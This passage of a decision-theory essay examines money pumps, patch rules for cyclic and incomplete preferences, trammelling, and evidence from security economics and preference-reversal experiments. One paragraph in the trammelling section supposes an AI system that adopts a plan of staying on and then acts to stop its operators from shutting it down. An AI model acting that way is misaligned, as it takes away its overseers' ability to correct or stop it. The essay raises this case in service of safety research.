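The main reason to expect few exploits, as Bales argued, is that an exploiter needs knowledge, a motive and the means. If an agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Suppose the agent deals with 10,000 people, one in ten of whom knows its preferences well enough to exploit them. If one in ten of those wants to, and one in ten of those has the right goods, there are ten possible exploiters, too few to justify spending $400 in the example above.

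An exploiter whom the agent stops may turn to fraud or threats, which a utility function does little to prevent. If half of the stopped exploiters take $20 in some other way, each prevented exploit saves an average of $12 rather than $22, and the agent has to prevent 34 exploits instead of 19 to break even.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly argues that an agent with inconsistent probabilities doesn't stand to lose much if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. It may even come out ahead by saving the effort of making its beliefs consistent. Refusing to bet is harder outside a racetrack, since planting a crop or buying a house also means acting on probabilities. But a farmer's inconsistent beliefs about rain and prices are less dangerous than a gambler's, because nobody arranges the weather to exploit them.

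Competition between traders can protect an agent too. If one trader charges the cyclic agent a cent for each swap, another can win its business by charging half a cent, and so on until the price barely covers the cost of trading. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a similar result for an economy in which consumers may have unusual preferences over time and mistaken beliefs about their future behavior. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with, even though a monopolist could exploit her.

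The theorem is reassuring about people who plan to save next month and then spend the money, but it doesn't directly cover someone with circular preferences among three goods. Competition also doesn't help the painting's owner much, because once she has swapped her painting for the letters, only one trader can sell it back to her. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), also considers markets where trading is costly, and finds exploitation plausible there only if people mispredict their own behaviour.

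The reason to expect many exploits is that adversaries will look for them, as Omohundro predicts. If they can find any weakness, an agent can't safely ignore weaknesses that rarely matter in ordinary trade. Events can also lead an agent in circles without an adversary, but Bales thinks this justifies only limited immunity to exploitation, which is likely to arise naturally. He accepts that adversaries seem to be a better reason for full immunity, because they could target any exploitable preference.

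He also notes that an adversary might gain access to an AI system's source code, but doesn't pursue the point. In the example with 10,000 people, if everyone knew the agent's preferences, the number of possible exploiters would rise from ten to a hundred. Exploiters could also test schemes on a copy of the agent and approach it only when they had one that worked. But a friend could read the same code and warn the agent before it lost anything. The loss L from that exploit would then be zero, and the agent would only have to make the patch.

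Research on computer security supports the view that an opponent who reacts is more dangerous than a fixed risk. In Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's influential economic model, the chance of a successful attack depends on how much the defender spends, but the attacker makes no choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker make choices too, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. So an agent that estimates N from its past trades will probably guess too low if someone has begun to study it.

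### When the agent can't foresee the offers

Unlike most patches, a utility function protects an agent against offers it didn't anticipate. The agent accepts a trade only if it values what it will have after paying at least as highly as what it has now. No sequence of offers can therefore return it to its starting point with less money, so it doesn't need to predict what the trader will do next.

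Thornley assumes that the agent knows what it will be offered. But his rule, which forbids taking anything worse than an option already turned down, often works without this knowledge. Suppose the painting's owner takes the letters without knowing that the trader will come back. When he offers to sell the painting back to her for a dollar, she only has to remember that she could have kept it for nothing. She needs foresight only to be sure that the rule will never make her act against a strict preference.

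That assurance failed for the man whose foreign employer unexpectedly closed, so he needs an exception to the rule. If the exception covers every surprise, a trader can abuse it by telling the owner he has finished dealing with her, then returning a week later to sell the painting back to her. A safer exception would apply only if everything still available is worse than something the agent has turned down. It would let the man accept the first firm's lower offer, but it would not let the owner buy back her painting, because she can still keep the letters, which she doesn't think are worse than the painting.

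Petersen's rule, DSM, depends more on foresight because it compares whole plans, and the agent can't plan for an offer it hasn't imagined. When an unexpected offer comes, the agent would have to revise its list of plans, including those it has already passed up, and check which of them were worse than others from the start. This would stop the owner from buying back her painting, but Petersen's proofs assume that agents know the possible trades in advance.

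Surprise does more harm to an agent that relies on foresight to manage cycles. In the three-cent scheme, the cyclic agent stopped at B because it could see the later offers. If it can't see them, it accepts each swap and loses three cents. But a trader who asks for a cent to go away needs the agent to believe he will make later offers, because otherwise it has no reason to pay him.

The same is true of an agent that violates independence. Suppose the agent that ranked the $3,000 and $4,000 gambles inconsistently holds a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of paying $3,000. A trader offers, for a dollar, to replace the prize with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The agent accepts because it prefers the resulting 20 per cent chance of $4,000. If the ticket wins, the trader offers to change the prize back to $3,000 for another dollar, and the agent accepts again because it now prefers the certain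 sum. It has lost one dollar if the ticket didn't win and two if it did. If it had known about the second offer, it would have refused the first, or it could have planned to refuse the second. In the break-even model, such surprises increase the number of exploits that get past the agent's patches without increasing m, the number that get past a utility function.

### Waiting for attacks in computer security

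Companies face a similar choice about their computer systems. They can look for weaknesses before anyone attacks, or wait and fix the ones attackers use. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that a company that waits can sometimes do almost as well, although security experts usually recommend looking ahead.

The model represents the system as a network of steps an attacker could take, such as breaking into a web server and then using it to reach a database. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. The more it spends on a step, the more the attacker must pay to use that step, though some steps are harder to defend than others. The attacker sees how the budget is divided, chooses a route, and collects whatever the places along it are worth to him. The defender then learns which route he took.

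The reactive defender begins knowing nothing about the system and never spends money on a step that no one has attacked. After each attack it moves some of its budget to the steps the attacker used, favouring those that are easier to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it with a proactive defender that knows the whole system but must choose one division of the same budget and keep it. They prove that the attacker's average profit per attack against the reactive defender exceeds his average profit against the best proactive one by at most

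B√(ln n / 2T) + B(ln n + s)/T,

where B is the budget, n the number of steps in the network, T the number of attacks, and s a measure of how easy the steps are to defend. The gap shrinks towards zero as T grows. For a network of 100 steps with s equal to 1, it is at most about 21 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks, and less than 2 per cent after 10,000. So the defender may need a great many attacks before the theorem guarantees that waiting is nearly as good.

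A reactive defender can do much better than a proactive one that is wrong about what attackers want. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker, and the proactive defender doesn't know which. If it divides its budget equally among them, the attacker spends a tenth of what he would have spent if it had protected only the right target, so he gets ten times the return on his spending. A reactive defender learns which target matters by seeing which one the attacker chooses.

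These results hold only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can see each attack and move its budget freely. Barth and colleagues say that waiting is a poor defence against catastrophe because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. They also warn against overreacting to the latest attack. The agent that bans one swap after each loss makes much the same mistake, since it protects itself only against an exact repetition.

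Another model explains why a defender might sensibly prevent some exploits and wait for others. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a company with 25 possible threats and a separate defence against each. The company knows what each defence costs, but only roughly which attacks would be cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows exactly, and uses the cheapest attack still open to him, but only if it is profitable. Each attack costs the company $25,000. The table compares a company that can buy defences only once with one that can buy more after each attack.

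| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought if it can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, the company that can wait buys fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent because it wastes less. When the company is very uncertain, buying any defences is worthwhile only because it can add more later. If it had to buy them all at the start, it would buy none and let every attack succeed.

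British bank cards show why defenders find it hard to predict the next attack. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had hoped. But criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and stolen card details for remote purchases, and losses from remote purchases rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then introduced devices to check PINs for online payments. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's costs, and they note that weak security can also harm others, so a delay that is cheap for a bank may still be bad for the public.

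In their results, waiting is less attractive when defences involve large costs that the company can't recover. At moderate uncertainty, such costs lead it to buy more protection at the start. The company can also pay to find out where it is weak. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to cover work done while the software is still being written. This work reduces the defender's uncertainty and makes attacks more expensive. For an agent, the equivalent would be to run the quick check for cycles before it starts trading.

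### How preferences differ from computer systems

Neither model includes an option quite like adopting a utility function. In the network model, spending money makes an attack more expensive but never impossible, and the proactive defender has no more to spend than the reactive one. In the model with 25 threats, a company that wants complete protection must buy many separate defences. A utility function removes every cycle and gap at once, at a cost that doesn't depend on their number. The models are therefore better evidence about when to install patches than about whether to replace them all with a utility function.

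Weaknesses in preferences may also be easier to list than weaknesses in software. Barth and colleagues cite evidence that people keep finding weaknesses in a piece of software at a roughly constant rate, so a company can't expect to finish repairing it. An agent's preferences could contain thousands of cycles and gaps, but decision theorists have already described the few kinds they belong to. An agent that has lost money to one gap can adopt a rule that covers the other gaps, which keeps N low without a utility function.

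A company also knows what it is protecting. A theft of $25,000 is the same loss before and after the company fixes the weakness. But if the cyclic agent reverses one of its preferences, it changes what counts as a loss, so it has to judge how much it would lose from each repair by the preferences it has when it decides.

The agent has a further advantage over a company, because a thief can steal from a company's database without its consent, but a money pump works only if the agent accepts each trade. An agent that suspects an exploit can refuse to trade while it works out what is wrong, and it loses only the good trades it might have made in the meantime. Waiting is therefore cheapest for an agent that can afford to stop trading for a while.

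## Do accumulated patches turn into a utility function?

An agent that repairs each weakness only after traders exploit it may change its preferences or rules many times. If those changes add up to a utility function, patching is a gradual way of adopting one, and the agent may pay more in total than if it had adopted one at the start. If they don't, the agent can keep avoiding losses without ever acquiring the utility function Omohundro predicted.

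The claim that patches turn into a utility function could mean that the agent's choices so far fit one. It could also mean that every choice the agent would make fits one, including in situations it will never meet. Or it could mean that the agent's preferences have changed, so that it now prefers some things to others where it previously had no preference.

The claim about past choices is the weakest. Suppose the painting's owner swaps her painting for the letters and then, following Thornley's rule, refuses to buy it back for a dollar. We can explain both choices by assigning 11 to the letters, 10 to the painting and 9 to the painting less a dollar. But we would be wrong to predict from these numbers that she would always swap the painting for the letters, because she still has a gap between them. Assigning the same number to everything would also fit any choices, so the claim is nearly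 trivial unless the function must at least rank more money above less.

With that requirement, a patched agent's choices can fail to fit any utility function even though it loses nothing. Suppose the owner can have either the letters or the painting and a dollar. She takes the letters, expecting no further offers. A year later, a stranger unexpectedly offers either to give her a dollar or to swap her letters for the painting and a dollar, and she makes the swap. Thornley's rule allows this because she has never turned down anything she prefers to the painting and a dollar. But a utility function that fits both choices would need

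u(letters) ≥ u(painting + $1) ≥ u(letters + $1),

which is impossible if she values the dollar.

Her dispositions don't fit a utility function either. If someone offers her a choice between the letters and the painting less a dollar, with no earlier offer, she may take either. If she has just turned down the painting, she always takes the letters. We could treat "the painting less a dollar, after turning down the painting" as a separate outcome with its own number, but Gustafsson's objection applies here too, because any behaviour looks consistent if every difference in history can count as a separate outcome.

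### Repairing cycles one at a time

Patches that change preferences are more likely to produce a utility function than patches that add rules. An agent with cyclic preferences can break the cycles one by one, but each fix can also create a new cycle.

The earlier agent with overlapping cycles prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, B to D, C to D and D to A, so it has one three-way cycle through A, B and C and another through A, B and D. If a trader has just led the agent around the first cycle, the agent can break that cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences.

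| Preference reversed | Three-way cycles left |
|---|---|
| A over B | None |
| B over C | One, through A, B and D |
| C over A | Two, through A, B and D and through A, C and D |

If the agent reverses its preference for B over C, it prefers C to everything else, and it can break the remaining cycle by reversing any preference in it. If it instead reverses its preference for C over A, it prefers A to C, C to D and D to A, which is a new cycle. When a trader exploits this cycle, the agent might go back to preferring C to A. It would then have its original preferences, and the process could repeat indefinitely. Each patch would stop the exploit that prompted it, but the agent would always remain exploitable.

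It can avoid this with some counting. For each option, it counts how many others it ranks that option above. B and C each beat two others, while A and D each beat one. If the agent has a strict preference between every two options, reversing a preference for X over Y reduces the number of three-way cycles by

(number of options Y beats) − (number of options X beats) + 1,

using the counts from before the reversal. This gives two for A over B, one for B over C and zero for C over A, as in the table. The counts can't keep falling all the way round a cycle, so every cycle contains a preference for some X over some Y that beats at least as many options as X does. By reversing a preference like that, the agent always removes at least one three-way cycle. It will eventually have none left, and its preferences will then form a ranking.

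To do the counting, the agent has to look at options outside the cycle that caused the loss, so it needs to know more about its preferences than a narrow patch requires. It may also reverse more preferences than necessary. A ranking still doesn't determine how the agent should compare gambles.

### Is a rule just a preference under another name?

An agent with gaps can follow a rule such as Thornley's without reversing any preference. Some of Thornley's readers doubted that following the rule leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. One asked how deciding always to choose the letters over the painting less a dollar differs from coming to prefer the letters. Another argued that an agent with gaps and a memory will look from the outside as if it assigns equal value to the things it first chose between. This reader thought the agent would eventually act as if its preferences were complete.

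Thornley replied that it depends on what counts as a preference. If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X, then the owner acquires a preference when she adopts the rule. But we usually also expect someone who prefers X to Y to take opportunities to make X more likely and Y less likely. Suppose the owner has a ticket that gives her an even chance of getting either the letters or the painting minus a dollar, and she can pay a cent to raise the chance of the letters to 60 per cent. If she preferred the letters by more than ten cents, she would pay. If she only has a rule against taking anything worse than what she has turned down, she has no more reason to pay than to refuse.

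This seems right, and it matters because an expected-utility maximizer must care about probabilities in just this way. The theory requires more than reliable choices between outcomes that are certain.

Thornley also thinks that completing all one's preferences at once is different from settling them as choices arise. If the owner has ten heirlooms and a gap between every two of them, she has to fill 45 gaps to complete her preferences. A trader who tries to exploit her with the painting and the letters gives her a reason to choose consistently between those two, but she can leave the other 44 gaps open.

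### Would an agent choose to fill its gaps?

An agent might still prefer to fill the gaps in its preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that doing so can leave it better off, judged by its original preferences. Wentworth had earlier argued that a system could refuse to swap two things in either direction, and so have no utility function, without doing anything wasteful. He changed his mind when the AI researcher Nate Soares pointed out that such a system could do better by making commitments.

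In their example, John and David share a pizza. They get three chances to swap it for one with a random topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new topping.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete. The painting's owner has the same pattern, with the letters in place of anchovy.

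John could promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together these swaps could take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer. But if they get many more chances to give up anchovy than to gain it, David will lose from the deal.

To simplify, suppose they get one offer each evening. On 20 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they veto every swap, David's total utility is 260. If they both make their promises, he eats 20 anchovy pizzas and 80 pepperoni, and his total falls to 220.

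Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the deal random. John makes his promise, and David makes his with a probability of one in four. On average, they gain 20 anchovy pizzas from John's promise and give up 20 because of David's, so they eat as much anchovy as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings. David's expected total rises from 260 to 280, and John's from 120 to 140.

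They claim that any agent with strongly incomplete preferences over a finite set of outcomes can improve its prospects in this way. If its preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function already fits them, assigning equal utility to outcomes that still have a gap between them. So an agent that can make commitments has a reason to keep making them until it has a utility function. They present this as a sketch and list several problems. For example, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, or might never get the chance to swap mushroom for anchovy.

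Thornley objects that the argument depends on the pair judging each swap separately and vetoing it if either of them likes the new pizza less. He proposes that they avoid any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by both utility functions and better by one. He calls this the Caprice Rule, and it works much like Petersen's DSM. If John and David apply it to all 100 evenings together, they will not veto every swap, because they would both do better by accepting the 20 offers of anchovy and 20 of the offers of pepperoni. They already get the benefit of the deal this way, so they don't need to sign it.

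Thornley argues that agents that can't see the later offers won't know they have missed anything and will have no reason to change. Wentworth replies that this leaves out agents that think about the future but don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that such an agent can assign probabilities to the offers. Suppose the owner thinks that if she takes the letters, there is an even chance that someone will offer her the painting and a dollar for them. She can then treat taking the letters as a gamble and compare it with keeping the painting.

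Thornley's argument is stronger when the agent makes its own plans, because any commitment it could make is also a plan it could follow. The argument for commitment works better when someone far-sighted, such as a designer, shapes a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case, and Thornley accepts that a designer could gain by completing such an agent's preferences. But he points out that the gain depends on which offers the agent is likely to get.

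Suppose an agent that can't look ahead must choose between the painting and the letters. Half the time, taking the letters would lead to an offer of the painting and a dollar, so an agent that takes the painting could have had a dollar more. The other half, taking the painting would lead to an offer of the letters and a dollar. Whichever the agent takes, it has a 50 per cent chance of missing a dollar, so the designer can't reduce that chance by giving it a preference. If the first kind of offer comes 60 per cent of the time, making the agent always take the letters reduces the chance to 40 per cent. But if the designer could give the agent foresight, the agent would never have to miss the dollar.

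Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never does better by keeping the gaps in its preferences. Thornley conceded that an agent may be indifferent to filling them and that he had not found a way to avoid this. An indifferent agent might fill its gaps for a trivial reason, such as saving some of the calculation that planning with gaps can require.

Another reader of *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that an agent following the Caprice Rule is indifferent because it expects to complete its preferences anyway, only lazily, like a program that computes a value only when needed. Thornley replied that the agent would have to face a very wide range of choices before its preferences were complete, which might take a long time or never happen.

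### How far does trammelling go?

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the process in which an agent with gaps in its preferences follows a patch rule through many choices and gradually comes to act as if its preferences were complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he tries to work out how much trammelling Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) causes.

If the agent knows which choices it will face, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that DSM causes none. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, just as if it preferred hay. But it could have gone to the water instead, and its preferences didn't change when it started walking. Similarly, an agent may carry out a plan that fits only one of the complete rankings compatible with its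 preferences, although it could have chosen a plan at the start that fits another.

Wentworth objected that this puts all the trammelling at the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He was thinking of an AI system that is supposed to have no preference about whether its operators shut it down. If the system picks a plan in which it stays on, it might then act to stop them from shutting it down, and the fact that it could have picked another plan would do little to reassure them. Petersen agreed that preference gaps alone would not make a system safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal has further requirements for this purpose.

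But he denied that the agent has complete preferences even when it picks the plan. Suppose the owner can have the painting, the painting and a dollar, or the letters, and she takes the letters. If she had the same three options again, she might take the painting and a dollar.

Wentworth is right about the choices we would observe once a plan is under way, and Petersen is right about what the agent is disposed to choose. The difference becomes harder to observe as plans get longer. Petersen treats any later decision as a continuation of the original series, so an agent that planned its whole life at the start would never face a fresh choice that could reveal the gaps in its preferences.

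Trammelling is easier to detect when the agent meets choices it hadn't imagined. Petersen proves that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, and the choices involve no chance. Suppose the owner thinks she must choose once between the painting and the letters, then finds she can swap them afterwards. Either is still acceptable to her, as it was at the start.

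New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose she takes the letters, expecting no further offers, and the trader then offers her the painting less a dollar. Petersen extends DSM to surprises with the rule that an agent must never take something if it knew it could have had something better. She knew she could have had the painting itself, so she must keep the letters, even though she has a gap between them and the new offer. If she had foreseen the offer, her original plan would have ruled out accepting it, and Petersen would not have called her refusal trammelling.

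He also proves that some gaps remain however many surprises the agent meets. Suppose its preferences are transitive and the choices involve no chance. If there are gaps between several options and the agent prefers nothing else to any of them, its choice among them remains arbitrary. He then divides the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. The agent can always choose the best option in each class, so it has at least as many options left as there are classes.

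Suppose the painting, the letters and the album can each come with no money, one dollar or two dollars, and the owner can compare two options only if they contain the same heirloom. She has nine options in three classes, one for each heirloom, and 27 gaps, or pairs of options she can't compare. Petersen's result guarantees that she can always choose freely between the three heirlooms with two dollars each, so it protects only three of the 27 gaps. The other 24 may also remain, depending on what she is offered. If she can have any of the nine options, the three protected gaps are the ones that matter.

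The division into classes assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. This is a demanding assumption, and it fails if enough money would settle the owner's choice. Suppose she prefers the painting and a million dollars to the letters. She can compare the painting and a million dollars with both the painting alone and the letters, but she still can't compare the painting alone with the letters. John and David's preferences fail in the same way, since they can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. For agents like these, only the proof that doesn't use classes applies, and it doesn't protect any option that is worse than another.

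### Risk and repeated gambles

An agent that patches its attitude to risk is under more pressure to behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Machina's patch was to have the agent count risks it has already borne. Border and Segal (1994) show in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that this patch brings an agent arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event has happened. They assume the agent's preferences are differentiable, which roughly means that its valuation of a gamble changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

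An example shows why. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its average payoff minus k times its variance, a measure of how spread out the payoffs are. These preferences can violate independence. The agent gets to choose a gamble X if an event with probability q happens, and otherwise gets nothing. The event happens. If the agent follows Machina, it still evaluates X as part of the whole gamble, whose value is

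q·E[X] − k(q·E[X²] − q²·E[X]²),

where E means the average. Dividing by q doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options, and gives

E[X − kX²] + kq·E[X]².

The term E[X − kX²] is an expected utility for an agent that assigns utility x − kx² to a payoff of x. Only the term kq·E[X]² can cause violations of independence, and it shrinks in proportion to q. If the event was ten coin tosses all landing heads, q is 1/1,024, so this term has about a thousandth of the weight it would have in a fresh gamble.

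Any particular sequence of many coin tosses is unlikely, so an agent that counted all its past risks could soon be very close to maximizing expected utility, though it would not have chosen the utility function. If the agent in the example would have received m on average had the event not happened, its utility for x approaches (1 + 2km)x − kx². Two agents with the same original attitude to risk could therefore end up with different utility functions because the prizes they missed out on had different averages.

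Accumulated patches don't always converge on a utility function. *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (Segal, 1997) shows that an agent can have separate preferences at each point in a series of choices and remain consistent over time without ever approaching expected utility, even if it judges a gamble between gambles only by the overall odds. Its updated preferences must resemble expected utility along one indifference curve (a set of gambles it ranks equally), but its other indifference curves can take any form. Whether the patches converge therefore depends on how the agent extends its preferences when it patches them.

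*Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) shows that an agent that nearly satisfies independence is close to having an ordinary utility function, and that the size of the violation determines how close. An agent that patched its large violations and ignored the small ones would therefore behave much like an expected-utility maximizer.

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong (2009) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that face many gambles. He replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom with two weaker conditions and keeps their other three axioms. The agent must not be risk-loving, meaning that it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. It must also value a gamble at close to its average payoff when the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is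 small enough relative to that average.

Suppose a coin toss wins the agent $2.50 on heads and loses it $1 on tails, for an average gain of 75 cents. A cautious agent might refuse a single toss because it would lose money half the time. But over 50 tosses it would gain $37.50 on average, with only about a 0.13 per cent chance of losing money. If the agent treats a gamble as nearly certain once the standard deviation is less than a tenth of the average gain, 545 tosses are enough. Refusing many of those tosses would then cost it more than the remaining risk could justify.

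Armstrong proves that, with enough gambles of this kind, the agent must accept those that make up nearly all of the total average gain. He assumes that the gambles are independent, that each has an average gain above some fixed positive amount, and that no standard deviation exceeds a fixed limit. Independence matters because if all 545 bets depended on the same toss, combining them would not make the result any more certain. The agent also has to consider the gambles together, since the theorem doesn't require it to accept any one of them alone.

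A more serious limitation is that Armstrong measures the average and the standard deviation in units of utility, so the agent must choose a utility function before the theorem applies. Armstrong acknowledged this after readers raised the point. The theorem gives an agent that already has a utility function a reason to maximize its expected value, but it doesn't show how an agent with patched preferences could get one.

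### Beliefs that become coherent in the limit

Blocking exploits does lead to full coherence in one case, but that case concerns beliefs rather than preferences. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Ordinary probability theory is too demanding because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem that follows from what it knows. A bookmaker who has proved a theorem can exploit a reasoner that hasn't.

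Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask only that the reasoner resist traders with limited computing power. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each statement, and anyone can buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Traders can use any strategy computable in polynomial time, which means the work doesn't grow exponentially as the days pass.

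Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for a share in "1 + 1 = 2". A trader can buy one share a day and, once someone has proved the statement, make 50 cents on each new share. His profits have no limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Similar traders force the reasoner's prices to converge and to agree with each other. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60 each time, making 20 cents per swing without ever holding more than one share. If exactly one of two statements is true but both prices settled at 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1. The two prices must therefore converge to a total of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the prices form a coherent set of probabilities.

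The algorithm in "Logical Induction" works much like an agent that accumulates patches. Each day it adds one more trader from a list of all efficiently computable traders, and it limits how much each can lose. It combines their trades into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader can make at most a tiny profit. It doesn't need to start with coherent beliefs or check directly that its beliefs are coherent.

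The result doesn't carry over to preferences because a proof can show that a price was wrong, but nothing similar determines the value of the letters. The painting's owner can stop the trader from profiting by assigning the letters any of many values, or by following a rule without assigning them a value. Coherent probabilities would not fill the gap in her preferences or remove a cycle from anyone else's. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which statements to think about.

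The result also puts no limit on how long the losses can continue. A trader who makes a million dollars and then never another cent has not exploited the reasoner under the paper's definition, because his profits are limited. A logical inductor does learn some patterns well before it sees the proofs. If a computer can quickly generate a series of provable statements, the reasoner will eventually give each new one a high probability on the day it appears, however long its proof is. But the theorem doesn't specify when this will begin.

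Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computer program can supply such dates for provable statements in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, the day by which its price must be within a cent of $1 if the statement is provable, the day by which it must be within a tenth of a cent, and so on. We could then search for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. We would eventually find a proof if the statement is provable and a missed deadline if it isn't, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to less than $1. We could therefore determine, for any statement, whether it is provable, which no program can do for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. An agent that patched its beliefs this way could know that they would become coherent without being able to calculate how much it would lose first.

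## What have people and programs done after being exploited?

Economists have exploited people for real money in the laboratory and recorded how those people responded. Most of these experiments use preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down. People might respond by correcting only the prices that cost them money, or they might learn something that also protects them in other situations.

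### Preference reversal

Suppose a safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. A risky bet has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both pay about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, but set a higher minimum price for selling the risky one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found this pattern in three experiments. When the bets were real, subjects chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one in 32 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 5 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. This inflates the price of the risky bet more, because its larger prize needs a larger adjustment.

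*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the many attempts to explain the finding away. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it, suspecting that subjects had no reason to think carefully. But the reversals persisted when they paid subjects according to their decisions.

A trader can easily exploit someone whose preferences reverse. Suppose she chooses the safe bet over the risky one but prices the safe bet at $3 and the risky one at $5. The trader sells her the risky bet for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no bet.

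Her preferences appear circular, but Braga thinks they more likely depend on how someone asks about them. On this view, she evaluates a bet one way when choosing and another way when pricing, and the results conflict. She can stop the loss by changing her prices or her choice.

She may have little reason to bother. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated in 1994 that reversals cost subjects in these experiments about 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was the one that counted for real money. Braga replies that Harrison could measure only part of the cost. If the risky bet is really worth $1 to the woman above, her price of $5 is $4 too high, but an observer who sees only her choice and her two prices can be sure of only $2 of the error. Her expected cost would then be four times Harrison's figure, though still small.

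### Trading against people who reverse

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tested whether exploitation reduces reversals. Their subjects chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and then repeated both steps. At the end of each run, the experimenters put some subjects through one round of losing trades for every pair on which they had reversed. These subjects knew that the experimenters could make any trade that fitted their answers, but nobody had told them about the money pump. Braga reports the results below, in which the size of a reversal is the difference between the prices of the two bets.

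| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The exploited group reversed about a third less often in the second run, while the other group hardly changed. But the exploited group started with more reversals and finished only slightly below the other, still reversing on more than a quarter of pairs. The second run also used the same pairs as the first, so some members may have corrected only the prices that had lost them money.

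Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the punishment for inconsistent answers faster and more obvious. They showed each of 83 subjects one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet the subject preferred and what a fair price for each would be. If the answers conflicted, they immediately traded against the subject, then presented the same pair again. They moved on to the next pair only when the answers agreed.

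On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of trading. The procedure guaranteed that everyone would eventually answer consistently on each pair, so the better test is what people did with a pair they hadn't seen.

| Pair | People already exploited | Reversals among them | People not yet exploited | Reversals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | – | 83 | 29 |
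| Second | 29 | 5 | 54 | 11 |
| Third | 40 | 1 | 43 | 6 |

On the second pair, people who had already lost money reversed about as often as people who hadn't. This is still some evidence of learning, because everyone in the first group had reversed before. The difference is clearer on the third pair, where there was one reversal among the 40 people who had been through the trades and six among the other 43.

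The repair was more general than a ban on one trade, because a subject could protect herself on every later pair by always pricing the bet she had just chosen higher than the other. But this rule is far from a utility function, since it doesn't determine what the prices should be. The woman who priced the safe bet at $3 and the risky one at $5 could raise the first price above $5 or cut the second below $3, and either would satisfy the experimenters. As Braga points out, nobody in this experiment could play the bets, so subjects had no reason to care which prices were right.

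### Does the lesson carry over?

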